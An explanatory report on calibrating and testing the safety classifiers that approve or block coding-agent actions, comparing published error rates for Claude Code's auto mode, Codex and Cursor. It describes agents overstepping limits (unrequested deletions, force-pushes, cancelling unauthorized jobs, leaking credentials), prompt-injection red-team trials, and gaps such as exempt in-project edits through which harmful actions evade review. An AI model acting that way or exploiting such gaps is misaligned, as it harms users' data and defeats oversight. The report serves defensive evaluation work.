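The labelled cases should also contain about the same share of harmful actions as real use. Suppose a team corrects its scores on a test set that is half harmful, and a new action then gets 50%. That score means the evidence favours neither harmful nor harmless, so if only one real action in 1,000 is harmful, the probability that this one is harmful is still 0.1%. Temperature scaling can't make this adjustment because it never changes a score of 50%, but Platt scaling can because it includes a shift.

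### Yes, no and "8 out of 10"

Claude Code's classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict rather than a probability, so a borderline "yes" looks the same as a confident one. Its threshold is implicit in the wording of its prompt, such as the first stage's instruction to err towards blocking.

A developer could instead use the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". But that number measures how strongly the model favours a word, which can depend on irrelevant details. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked language models whether to flag pieces of text as unsafe, with the letters A and B standing for the two answers. Swapping the letters changed the main type of error from false alarms to misses, or the reverse, in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

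A model can be asked to rate its own confidence, but an answer of "8 out of 10" doesn't necessarily mean it is right 80% of the time. The scale is also too coarse, because its lowest step above zero is 1 in 10 and the threshold in the example above was 1 in 1,000.

Some scores are not probabilities. When Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, a 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database, regardless of how likely that damage was. Yang's AgentTrust reports a "confidence" that is normally one of four constants, chosen by which kinds of warning sign the action triggered. An action with no warning signs always gets 0.60. If that were a probability, four in ten of these clean verdicts would be wrong. An early version of the Codex reviewer could return a whole-number risk score alongside a level of low, medium or high, according to the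 code change *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI*. A team can use such a score to rank actions, but has to compare it with outcomes before using it in the cost rule.

Hu tested six general-purpose models on seven content-moderation benchmarks, using about 200 items from each, half of the items harmful. All six models were overconfident. The average gap between the probability a model gave its chosen answer and how often it was right ranged from 13 to 37 percentage points. The models' self-ratings had smaller gaps, of 4 to 19 points, but the word probabilities were better at picking out which answers were likely to be wrong. Fitting a single temperature to each model shrank the gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

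Four guard models trained specifically to detect unsafe content had an average gap of 13 points on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data, while the general models averaged about 20. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) offers one explanation for poor calibration in general models, citing evidence that training on human preferences may make a model's output probabilities less reliable.

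Good calibration and good detection don't always go together. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B had one of the two smallest gaps but missed 54% of the harmful items. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models it tested but gave less reliable confidence estimates. The paper's own model had the lowest calibration error, about 9 points. These results all concern text moderation, mostly by small open models. Comparable measurements for the classifiers in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor don't seem to exist.

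If a team writes into the policy how bad each kind of error would be and lets the model weigh them, instead of using probabilities, different models may act as if they had very different thresholds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested something close to this. Eight models made predictions about matters such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, with information about how accurate each prediction was likely to be, then chose whether to act on the prediction or hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when the expected accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%, although both models came from the same family and had the same kind of information.

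Telling models how bad an error would be helped some more than others. When the prompt said that an error was four times as bad as handing over the decision, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice by that measure in 64% of cases, up from 62%. With extended reasoning, it reached 79%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning. These models were judging their own predictions rather than another agent's actions. Still, the results suggest that replacing the model inside a classifier could move its threshold even if nobody edits the policy.

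### Anthropic's two stages

When a classifier gives only verdicts, its error rates are the best evidence of where its threshold lies. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode, which it had measured on its own product.

| | Harmless actions stopped (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
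| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged. The first stage flags 8.5 of every 100 harmless actions, and the second releases 8.1 of those (about 95%), leaving 0.4 blocked. The first stage flags 93.4 of every 100 harmful actions, and the second releases 10.4 of those (about 11%), leaving 83 blocked. The second stage can't catch a harmful action that the first let through, so the two together miss at least as many as the first does alone.

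The second stage is clearly good at telling flagged harmless actions from flagged harmful ones, since it releases the harmless ones more than eight times as often. But the 11% is based on only 52 actions and could be far from the true figure.

For the synthetic data leaks, the same calculation gives a release rate of about 4%. One possible reason is that users often say things that sound like permission to delete or overwrite something, but rarely like permission to send credentials to a stranger. The leaks may also have been easier to recognize because they were generated for the test.

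### When harmful actions are rare

How many blocks will be correct depends on both the error rates and the base rate, which is the share of classified actions that are harmful. The table applies the error rates for both stages to 10,000 actions under three hypothetical base rates.

| Assumed harmful actions in 10,000 | False blocks | Correct blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
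| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 17% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 | 68% |

In the middle row, about one block in six is correct, even though the classifier stops just 0.4% of harmless actions. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the classifier still stops more harmless actions than harmful ones.

A classifier can save time even when most of its blocks are wrong. If each false block loses 1 minute and each missed harmful action loses 1,000, then 40 false blocks lose 40 minutes and 8 correct ones save about 8,000. A user who sees five wrong blocks for each right one may still conclude that the classifier is useless. A low threshold makes such a ratio likely, because if a classifier stops actions at a 0.1% risk of harm, about 999 in every 1,000 actions exactly at that threshold will be harmless.

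The middle row can also be used to check whether the second stage is worth adding. Alone, the first stage would stop about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 harmful ones. The second stage releases about 810 of the stopped actions, one of which is harmful (0.13%). By the cost rule, releasing that group is right only if the threshold is above 0.13%, which means a miss must be less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. If a false block wastes 1 minute and a miss wastes 1,000, the release is a slight mistake, but it is clearly right if a false block wastes 15.5 minutes.

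Each false block would also do more harm if there were many more of them. In a session with 200 classified actions, the first stage alone would falsely block 17 on average, and auto mode pauses after 20 blocks. Anthropic's choice therefore looks reasonable, but this conclusion depends on the assumed base rate. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, a miss would have to be about 7,800 times as bad as a false block before the second stage did more harm than good.

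With both stages running and a false-block rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block in 200 classified actions is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%, if the blocks are independent. They probably aren't, because a server missing from the trusted list can trigger a block each time the agent contacts it. With such clustering, more sessions have no false blocks and the rest have several. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block from mid-May 2026 onwards. Independent blocks at a 0.4% rate would produce that figure if sessions had about 26 classified actions, and clustered blocks would produce it in longer sessions.

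The ranking of two classifiers can reverse with the share of harmful content and the weight given to misses and false alarms. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B did best when at most 5% of the content was harmful and both errors were weighted equally. It missed over half of the harmful items, but there were few to miss, and it raised few false alarms. When a miss was weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, models that missed less had the advantage.

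### Different thresholds for different harms

Using a single threshold for every action means treating every miss as equally harmful. Suppose a false block always wastes 1 minute. The threshold should then be 9% for overwriting a scratch file if a miss wastes 10 minutes, 0.1% for damaging a production database if a miss wastes 1,000 minutes, and 0.001% for leaking customer data if a miss wastes 100,000 minutes. False blocks also vary in harm. Stopping an agent that is undoing a faulty release during an outage does far more harm than delaying a package installation.

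In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assigned a penalty of 5 to allowing an action that needed approval, 50 to allowing one that should never run, and 1 to sending a safe action to a person. Fixed rules and a language model scored 125 coding-agent actions from 0 to 100, and Turan looked for the threshold with the lowest total penalty. With Claude Haiku as the model, that threshold was 0, which means sending everything to a person. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, it was 10, which let only a small fraction of the actions run automatically.

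This result is weak evidence about ordinary use, because Turan chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. Suppose instead that 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, all with the highest penalty. Sending every action to a person would give a total penalty of about 10,000, and allowing every action would give 500. A calibrated probability takes the base rate into account, but a threshold on a raw score must be tuned on realistic traffic and retuned whenever the share of harmful actions changes.

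Each threshold also needs its own evidence, and a team that divided 52 harmful examples among four kinds of harm would have about 13 of each. A team can make some of these distinctions with a written policy instead of numeric thresholds. Auto mode launched with more than twenty block rules, in groups such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security settings and bypassing review. Narrow exceptions cover routine cases such as installing packages that the project already lists.

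Some teams may be unable to put a number on the harm a miss would cause. *CORA* (2026), a design for agents that operate mobile apps, instead sets its threshold by limiting the share of all steps that are both harmful and executed. In the middle row of the base-rate table, that share is about 1.7 in 10,000. A team still has to choose the limit, and one that is too high can make the method pointless. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, a limit of 0.1% would allow the classifier to approve everything.

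### Rules that no score can override

As the potential harm from a missed high-risk action grows, the threshold approaches zero, and eventually no classifier is accurate enough to apply it. Distinguishing a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.01% would take far more labelled actions than any developer has described collecting. For the worst harms, a team can skip the risk estimate and apply a fixed rule to the whole category of actions.

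*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for when an agent should stop and ask a person. The agent should ask when its estimated chance of success is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the action would exceed a spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a highly confident agent must still ask if either of the other two applies. AgentTrust similarly applies the most severe verdict among its matching rules.

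Claude Code's hard denies block sending code or secrets to outside parties, even when a user asks for it, and organizations can add their own rules that work the same way. These rules guard against misread consent because the classifier doesn't have to decide whether the user's words cover the action.

However, a language model still has to identify forbidden actions, so a leak it misses can get through. A sandbox with no network access doesn't have this weakness, but it also blocks legitimate connections.

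Codex policies can similarly specify classes of denial that users may not override, according to OpenAI. Organizations can also require a person to approve certain actions. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), a blog post about Codex's automatic reviewer, gives a sample policy that requires explicit user approval for any change to the files that define a company's servers and networks, regardless of the reviewer's risk rating.

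A hard denial also stops every harmless action in its category, a false-positive rate of 100%. That is acceptable where harmless cases are rare or a person can easily do the job by hand. A ban on sending code outside the company would be much more disruptive for a team whose agent publishes open-source code every day, and that team would need to define the category more narrowly.

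## What is a classifier tested on, and how many cases are enough?

To check a threshold, or a written policy used in place of one, a team needs actions whose correct verdict it already knows. Each test case consists of a proposed action, the context the classifier would have received, and a label giving the correct verdict.

### Cursor's test set

Cursor has published the most detailed account of building such a set. Gomes and McPeak started with about 12 hours of internal developer sessions, cut the material down, merged repeats of common actions, and ended with 6,122 labelled rows. That is one row every seven seconds, so the 12 hours were probably half a day of use by many developers at once. A sample that short may contain no release day, outage or end-of-month job.

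Merging repeated actions saves labelling work and keeps a few commands from dominating the result, but the error rate then counts each distinct action once, however often it occurs. Suppose developers run one harmless test command 1,000 times a day and 999 other harmless commands once each. A classifier that blocks only the test command has a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the merged set, but it blocks about half of the day's actions. To predict how often users will have a harmless action blocked, a team has to weight each row by how often the action occurs, or keep a second sample with the repeats left in.

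Gomes and McPeak don't report how many generated cases they added for the rare harms, or the classifier's error rates on either part of the set. So their account is useful as a description of method, but it isn't evidence that Cursor's classifier is accurate.

Labels also go out of date, because a verdict is right or wrong only under a particular policy. If a new policy treats restarting a shared test server as disruptive, every old "allow" label for such a restart is wrong, and a classifier that correctly follows the new policy is scored as making an error. When Gomes and McPeak changed the categories of behaviour the classifier should recognize, they relabelled or rebuilt the test set. A team that does this can compare scores from before and after the change only if it reruns the old classifier on the new labels.

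Cursor runs its tests through the same backend loop it uses in production, so they cover the files the classifier opens, any setting that swaps in another model, and responses that the software can't read. Sending the policy and the action straight to the model would be simpler but would miss all of these. The tests check the final verdict and, when the classifier needed to look inside the project, what context it used. The context check can catch lucky answers, such as approving `python script.py` without opening the script when the script happens to be harmless.

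Gomes and McPeak's check for unstable verdicts, such as six allows and four blocks for the same action, works better with more runs. If the classifier has a 60% chance of allowing an action each time, three runs will all agree 28% of the time, and the problem will go unnoticed. Ten runs will all agree only 0.6% of the time. Milder instability is harder to find, since an action the classifier allows 95% of the time will still get ten identical verdicts in about 60% of ten-run tests.

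This check is easy to run because it needs no labels, but a classifier that misreads "clean up the PR" the same way every time will pass it.

### Anthropic's three sets

Anthropic tested auto mode on three separate sets, each suited to a different question.

| Set | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | How often the classifier stops ordinary work at Anthropic | The miss rate; false blocks in companies that work differently |
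| 52 real overeager actions | Misses on the kinds of overreach that somebody noticed | Misses on harm that nobody noticed; how common overreach is |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses on leaks, many of them disguised | Misses on other harms; whether real leaks resemble the generated ones |

Counting every stopped call in the first set as a false block is reasonable only if the calls were harmless, and Anthropic doesn't describe how it established that. The full classifier stopped about 40 of the 10,000 calls, which a person could read in an afternoon. If three of them were correct blocks, the false-positive rate would barely change. Finding the harmful calls that the classifier missed would mean reading the other 9,960, nearly all of them harmless, which is why Anthropic needed other sets to measure misses.

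The set of 52 is small, and Anthropic also used it to tune the first stage, adjusting that stage until it caught more of these actions than the second did. A setting chosen because it does well on particular cases usually does somewhat worse on new ones, since part of its good score was luck. The standard protection is a held-out set of test cases that the people tuning the classifier have never seen. With so few real examples, setting aside half would have left only 26 for tuning and 26 for testing.

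The synthetic leaks include web requests that carry sensitive data, code pushed to untrusted servers, and credentials in web addresses. There are enough of them to estimate the miss rate fairly precisely, but only for this type of harm. Pooling them with the 52 real actions would give an overall miss rate of about 6%, but that rate would mostly reflect the synthetic leaks.

### When "the user approved it" means "safe"

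The cheapest labels come from users. Each answered permission prompt records an action and the user's decision, so a team can label every approved action "harmless" without paying anyone to review it. But if users approve actions carelessly, some of those labels will be wrong.

OpenAI's figure for Codex depends on labels of this kind. Trębacz and colleagues compared the automatic reviewer's decisions with users' approvals in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. As an invented example, suppose the sample had 10,000 user-approved requests, 20 of them harmful, and the reviewer denied 90, including 15 of the harmful ones. If users' approvals are treated as correct, all 90 denials count as errors, although only 75 are, and the 5 harmful requests that the reviewer approved count as correct approvals.

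The 99.1% score is decent evidence that the reviewer seldom obstructs work that users want done, and Trębacz and colleagues present it as a measure of usability. It isn't evidence about misses, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on this test. They measured misses separately on synthetic cases. Requests that users refused would have been more informative about misses, but the published results don't include a score for them.

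Careful users can produce bad labels too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and filesystems, notes that approval prompts show a command rather than its effects on files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports the study analysed.

A user's approval can be the wrong label for a test case, because it comes after the classifier has to decide. For example, an agent told to "clean up the PR" proposes a force-push, and the user reads the prompt and agrees. That authorizes the action, but when the classifier had to decide, the only evidence was a request that didn't mention overwriting anything. Blocking was the right verdict then, and labeling the case "approved" counts that verdict as an error.

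These flaws matter even more if a developer trains a classifier on past approvals. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts users' permission decisions, with 94.4% accuracy on the predictions it is confident about. It also found that users tend to grant more access than necessary, so a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would grant too much as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

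Someone may refuse a harmless command because it is slow or the plan has changed. Anthropic selected its 52 cases from refused and flagged actions instead of counting every refused action as harmful.

### Checking the answer key

A better label comes from a person who reads the conversation up to the proposed action, knows what the action would do, and applies a written policy without seeing the user's answer or the classifier's verdict. Even then, people disagree. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) used three outside annotators with PhD-level training to judge whether particular pieces of context could legitimately influence an agent's choice of tool or argument. Each gave 2,400 labels from four options, and their exact agreement was 67%.

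Some disagreement about risk probably comes from differences in tolerance. Turan had language models play three reviewers judging the same 125 coding-agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. The majority verdict matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. Simulated reviewers are poor evidence of how much people disagree, but the example shows how the same classifier's score could depend on who labelled the test cases.

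Reading thousands of cases is slow, so developers often have a program or another language model write the labels and a person check a sample. The published checks mostly look reassuring. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) studies agents that do more checking than a task needs, and its automatic labels matched a blind annotator's on 92 of 96 actions. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) builds tests of whether agents comply with policies, and a reviewer agreed with the existing labels on 98 of 100 sampled episodes.

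*AgentPolicyForge* states that the second figure, 98%, doesn't estimate label accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 had proposed the labels, a person had checked each one, and cases that failed the check were thrown out rather than relabelled. The sample therefore contained only cases on which the person and the model had already agreed. Throwing out disputed cases also tends to make a test easier, because they are often the hard ones.

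A classifier can agree with a human reader on most cases simply because most cases are harmless. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) used fixed rules to label problems in records of agents extracting information from datasheets. The rules matched a human reader, working blind, on 24 of 27 records, or 89%. But the reader found problems in only six records, and the rules caught three of those. A program that labeled every record clean would have matched the reader on 21 of 27.

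Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each side uses each label. In this example it is 72%, so κ is (0.89 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.61. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. κ needs to measure agreement between independent judgments, so it should be calculated before any disagreements are resolved. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports a κ of 0.917 between a model's independent permission labels and an expert's, and 0.967 after the disagreements were resolved.

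*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a one-page rules file improves the work of four coding agents. Automatic checkers searched 168 finished pieces of code for certain kinds of bug and reported 31 findings. Dhuri reviewed each finding without knowing whether the agent had worked with the rules file, and rejected all 31. In fourteen cases, a checker for unsafe comparisons of money had flagged harmless comparisons of payment identifiers. Another eight were database queries that inserted only fixed text and handled every outside value safely.

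The errors could easily have led to a false conclusion. The checkers had reported 11 bugs without the rules file and 6 with it, a difference in the direction Dhuri had predicted, but both counts were zero after the reading.

The result shows why somebody has to read the raw findings before counting them. These checkers matched fixed patterns in code, and one person did all the rereading, so a language model labelling agent actions wouldn't necessarily be wrong 31 times out of 31.

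The same study also shows the opposite error. It used text patterns to search the agents' final messages for signs that an agent had asked a person before a destructive step. Dhuri at first reviewed only the 7 messages the patterns flagged, and all were correct. A later search with broader patterns brought the total to 28, because the original patterns had missed phrases such as "decision needed from a person". They had also found only 16 of 27 messages that pointed out a planted instruction. The later readings were no longer blind. Some messages that neither search picked out remain unread, so even the new totals may be too low.

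A team that rereads only the actions its classifier blocked will find the false blocks but learn nothing about the risky actions it let through, so the team also needs to read a random sample of the allowed actions.

### What nine misses in 52 cases can show

Even with perfect labels, a small test set leaves the true error rate quite uncertain. Auto mode's 17% miss rate is nine misses in 52 cases, and another 52 actions of the same kind might have produced six or thirteen. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If many teams each drew their own sample and calculated one, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

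For yes-or-no results from small tests, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval. With n cases, an observed rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For nine misses in 52, this gives a miss rate of 19.6% ± 10.2 points, so the classifier might miss anywhere from about 9% to 30% of overeager actions.

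The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 7% to 28% here. It fails when a test produces no misses, because the interval is then 0% to 0%, even if the test had only three cases. The formula also relies on an approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

The table applies the Wilson formula to Anthropic's results for the full classifier, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

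| Error | Count | Published rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls stopped | about 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Overeager actions missed | about 9 of 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic leaks missed | about 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The number that matters most for safety is the least precise. Narrowing its interval to about five percentage points either way would require testing on roughly 220 overeager actions. The intervals also account only for random sampling error, so they are valid only if the cases are a random sample of the actions of interest and the labels are right.

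Small test sets also make it hard to tell whether a change helped. Suppose a team rewrites the policy and misses on the same 52 cases fall from nine to six, with three cases improving and none getting worse. If the rewrite had no real effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would improve one time in eight. Five improvements with no setbacks would happen by chance one time in 32, which is stronger evidence. Comparing the versions case by case is better than comparing their overall rates, because both were tested on the same easy and hard cases.

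### When a test finds no misses

A classifier that catches every harmful case in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is r, the chance of catching all n independent harmful cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 3/n. A classifier that caught all 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test could therefore still have a miss rate of nearly 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmful cases with no misses, and more if there are any misses.

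| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 1% or more | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

Three hundred harmful cases is a minimum, and a good classifier will often fail a test of that size. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% target but has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 cases. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the team would need roughly 2,100 harmful cases and could accept up to 13 misses.

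Harmful cases accumulate very slowly in real use. If 10 in 10,000 classified actions are harmful, as in one of the earlier examples, a team must label about 300,000 actions to find 300 harmful ones. It also needs a separate set of cases for each kind of harm it wants to make a claim about. Showing a miss rate below 1% for each of twenty block rules, fewer than auto mode has, would take at least 6,000 harmful cases. Generating cases is the only practical way to reach such numbers, so the most precise miss rates will usually be measured on invented cases.

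### Ten runs of one case are not ten cases

Running each case several times adds little information about cases that aren't in the test set, so it doesn't replace a larger sample. If a classifier is run ten times on a case it tends to judge correctly, it will probably be right all ten times, and on a case it tends to misjudge, it may be wrong all ten times. The extra runs measure how stable the verdict is, which is what Gomes and McPeak used them for.

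The design effect measures how much information is lost when runs of the same case are correlated. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. For example, ten runs of one case are equivalent to ten independent cases if ρ is 0, but only one if ρ is 1.

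In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each against Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If runs of the same scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 independent attempts, and the bound would be 4.2%. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, were 0.5, the test would amount to about 131 independent attempts, for a bound of 2.3%. Because no attempt succeeded, the results can't be used to estimate ρ, so the safest bound to use is 4.2%.

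Against Codex with its automatic reviewer, 42 of the 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. Anthropic's article doesn't break these down by scenario, so they could have come from as few as five scenarios that worked nearly every time, or from 42 that each worked once. The first pattern would suggest a few specific holes that OpenAI could close, and the second would suggest general unreliability.

Different cases can also be related. The 160 authorization tests by Jing and colleagues come from 40 scenarios, and they note that the inputs are not independent scenarios. For the two configurations that made no errors, counting the 80 forbidden actions separately gives an upper bound of 3.8% on the miss rate, while counting the 40 scenarios gives 7.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for results like these, which widen the margin of error more when the results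 within each group are more alike.

Generated cases are especially likely to be correlated with one another. Suppose 1,000 leak attempts came from 20 templates, 50 from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within a template. The design effect would be 10.8, so the set would be only as informative as about 93 independent cases. A measured miss rate of 5.7% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 12%, instead of the 4.4% to 7.3% that 1,000 independent cases would give. Anthropic doesn't describe how varied its generated leaks were.

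Anthropic's published miss rate for the first stage, 6.6%, may be an average over several runs. No whole number of misses in 52 cases gives that figure, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. But 24 misses in seven runs of all 52 cases, for example, would give 6.6%. Anthropic doesn't say how it calculated the rate. If it did average several runs, the result depends less on the randomness of any single run, but it still rests on the same 52 actions.

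## Why do published error rates differ so much?

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions. On 4 April, eleven days after auto mode launched, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a miss rate of 81%. Auto mode can't have changed much in eleven days, so most of the gap must come from what the two groups tested and how they counted.

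### A test of ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for Claude Code. The requests cover four routine operations tasks: cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, cleaning up stored files, restarting services and deleting branches. The user's goal is always clear, but the request leaves some doubt about what the agent may touch. Each task has 32 requests, one for each combination of how specifically the request describes the target (four levels), how much the operation covers (four levels), and whether it concerns a development or a production system.

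A fixed answer key lists the targets the agent may change and those it must leave alone. In one job-cancellation case, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, which produced 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus then judged each action against the key.

A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. At the same rate of disagreement, about 30 labels would be disputed across all 253 actions. Even if all 30 were wrong in the way that most favours auto mode, the miss rate would still be about 69%, so labelling errors can't explain the gap.

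The table separates actions the classifier reviewed from those auto mode allowed without review. The counts in the first two rows can be calculated from the published totals and rates.

| | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, stopped | Harmless, allowed | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed (160 actions) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Not reviewed (93 actions) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
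| All (253 actions) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The first row is worse for the classifier than the 81% suggests. The classifier blocked 30% of the harmful actions it reviewed and 32% of the harmless ones, so on this benchmark it did about as well as blocking three actions in ten at random. Making it stricter would probably have added false blocks as fast as it reduced misses. Something similar happened when the requests concerned production systems. The false-positive rate over all actions rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, but auto mode still missed 74.7% of the harmful actions.

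Retries inflate the number of false blocks somewhat. When the classifier blocked a legitimate command to restart services, the agent often tried again with individual commands, and each further block counted as another error. Restarting services had the highest false-positive rate of the four tasks, at 29.5%.

### Actions the classifier never sees

The 93 unreviewed actions, 36.8% of the total, were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts from review. In AmPermBench, some project files recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so an edit could have the same effect as a command. Counting these edits as misses measures the whole permission system, and leaving them out measures the classifier's judgment. The two are related by

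share of harmful actions stopped = share that reach the classifier × recall on those actions

In AmPermBench, 91 of the 142 harmful actions (64%) reached the classifier. It stopped 27 of them (30%), so auto mode stopped 19% of all harmful actions. Even with a perfect classifier, auto mode would have missed the 36% that never reached it.

The effect of the exemption depends on the project. In AmPermBench, agents edited files more often when they didn't find the simulated command-line tool for the task, and the miss rate ranged from 53.1% for cancelling jobs to 92.9% for cleaning up stored files. In a project that contains only source code, most edits are harmless and easy to undo. Ji and colleagues expect the exemption to matter more where project files control live infrastructure or data pipelines.

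The exemption probably contributes little or nothing to Anthropic's 17%. The classifier's first stage missed only 6.6% of the same 52 actions, so either at most about three of the 52 were exempt edits, or Anthropic ran the classifier on exempt edits too.

The recall OpenAI reports for Codex's automatic reviewer also covers only harmful actions among the requests to leave the sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage that other actions can do, which gives more protection than simply exempting them from review. But an agent can still delete a user's work inside a folder it is allowed to edit.

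### How 17% and 81% can both be right

A classifier can have very different miss rates on two sets of harmful actions even when both are measured correctly. Suppose it misses 5% of blatant cases and 70% of ambiguous ones. It would then miss 18% of a set in which one case in five is ambiguous, and 70% of a set in which every case is.

Anthropic's 52 actions probably include more blatant cases than AmPermBench does, because somebody had to notice each one, and a mass deletion is easier to notice than the deletion of one wrong branch. Auto mode seems to have a similar bias. Ji and colleagues found that it flagged broad operations more readily than precise unauthorized ones, although differences in the mix of tasks explain part of this.

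AmPermBench also depends heavily on facts that the classifier doesn't receive. For example, a command to cancel `job-dev-4812-s` doesn't show that the job is off limits. The agent might learn this by querying the cluster, but the classifier doesn't receive tool results. Ji and colleagues conclude that checking whether a target is authorized would require information about the environment that the classifier's design deliberately leaves out.

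The two tests also define harm differently. For job cancellation, the answer key lists the same authorized jobs at all four levels of specificity, so correctly guessing the job from a vague request counts as harmless. Under Anthropic's policy, the guess itself is a reason to block. Some of the 22 false blocks may therefore be correct by Anthropic's standard, but some of the 47 harmless actions that the classifier allowed would become misses, so relabelling wouldn't necessarily improve its score.

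Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction. They tested one model on four synthetic tasks with simulated tools, and they warn against extrapolating from their results to ordinary traffic. That caution is right, but the result shouldn't be dismissed, because two of the four tasks closely resemble Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode is designed to block, "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job". On job cancellation, auto mode missed more than half of the harmful actions.

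The 81% describes auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and given the classifier more information about repositories. Its documentation now also lists deletions of certain critical folders among the actions that no allow rule can approve. These changes could have lowered the miss rate on some tasks, but in October Wu and colleagues still described edits inside the project as exempt.

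Wu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the workload matters. They ran the same six approval systems, including auto mode, on two benchmarks, and used the same agent model to propose the commands in both. SABER consists of 682 legitimate development requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out naively. Between 14.8% and 21.2% of these tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. On Wu and colleagues' own benchmark, which hides the harm inside a tool, the range was 35.3% to 94.1%, so even the best system there did worse than the worst system on SABER.

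A task also ends without harm if the agent never attempts anything harmful, so these percentages are not miss rates. How often an agent attempts something harmful can depend on a small part of the request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared pairs of scenarios with and without an explicit declaration of consent in the prompt. Removing the declaration raised the share of Claude Code runs with overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. That figure measures the agent's behaviour, so its similarity to auto mode's 17% miss rate is a coincidence.

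### The same actions under a clearer policy

Error rates can also change a great deal when the model and the test set stay the same. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested classifiers on 2,643 synthetic tool calls, labelled blind against 28 rules. The models received two versions of the policy, one of which used examples and counterexamples to show what each rule does and does not cover.

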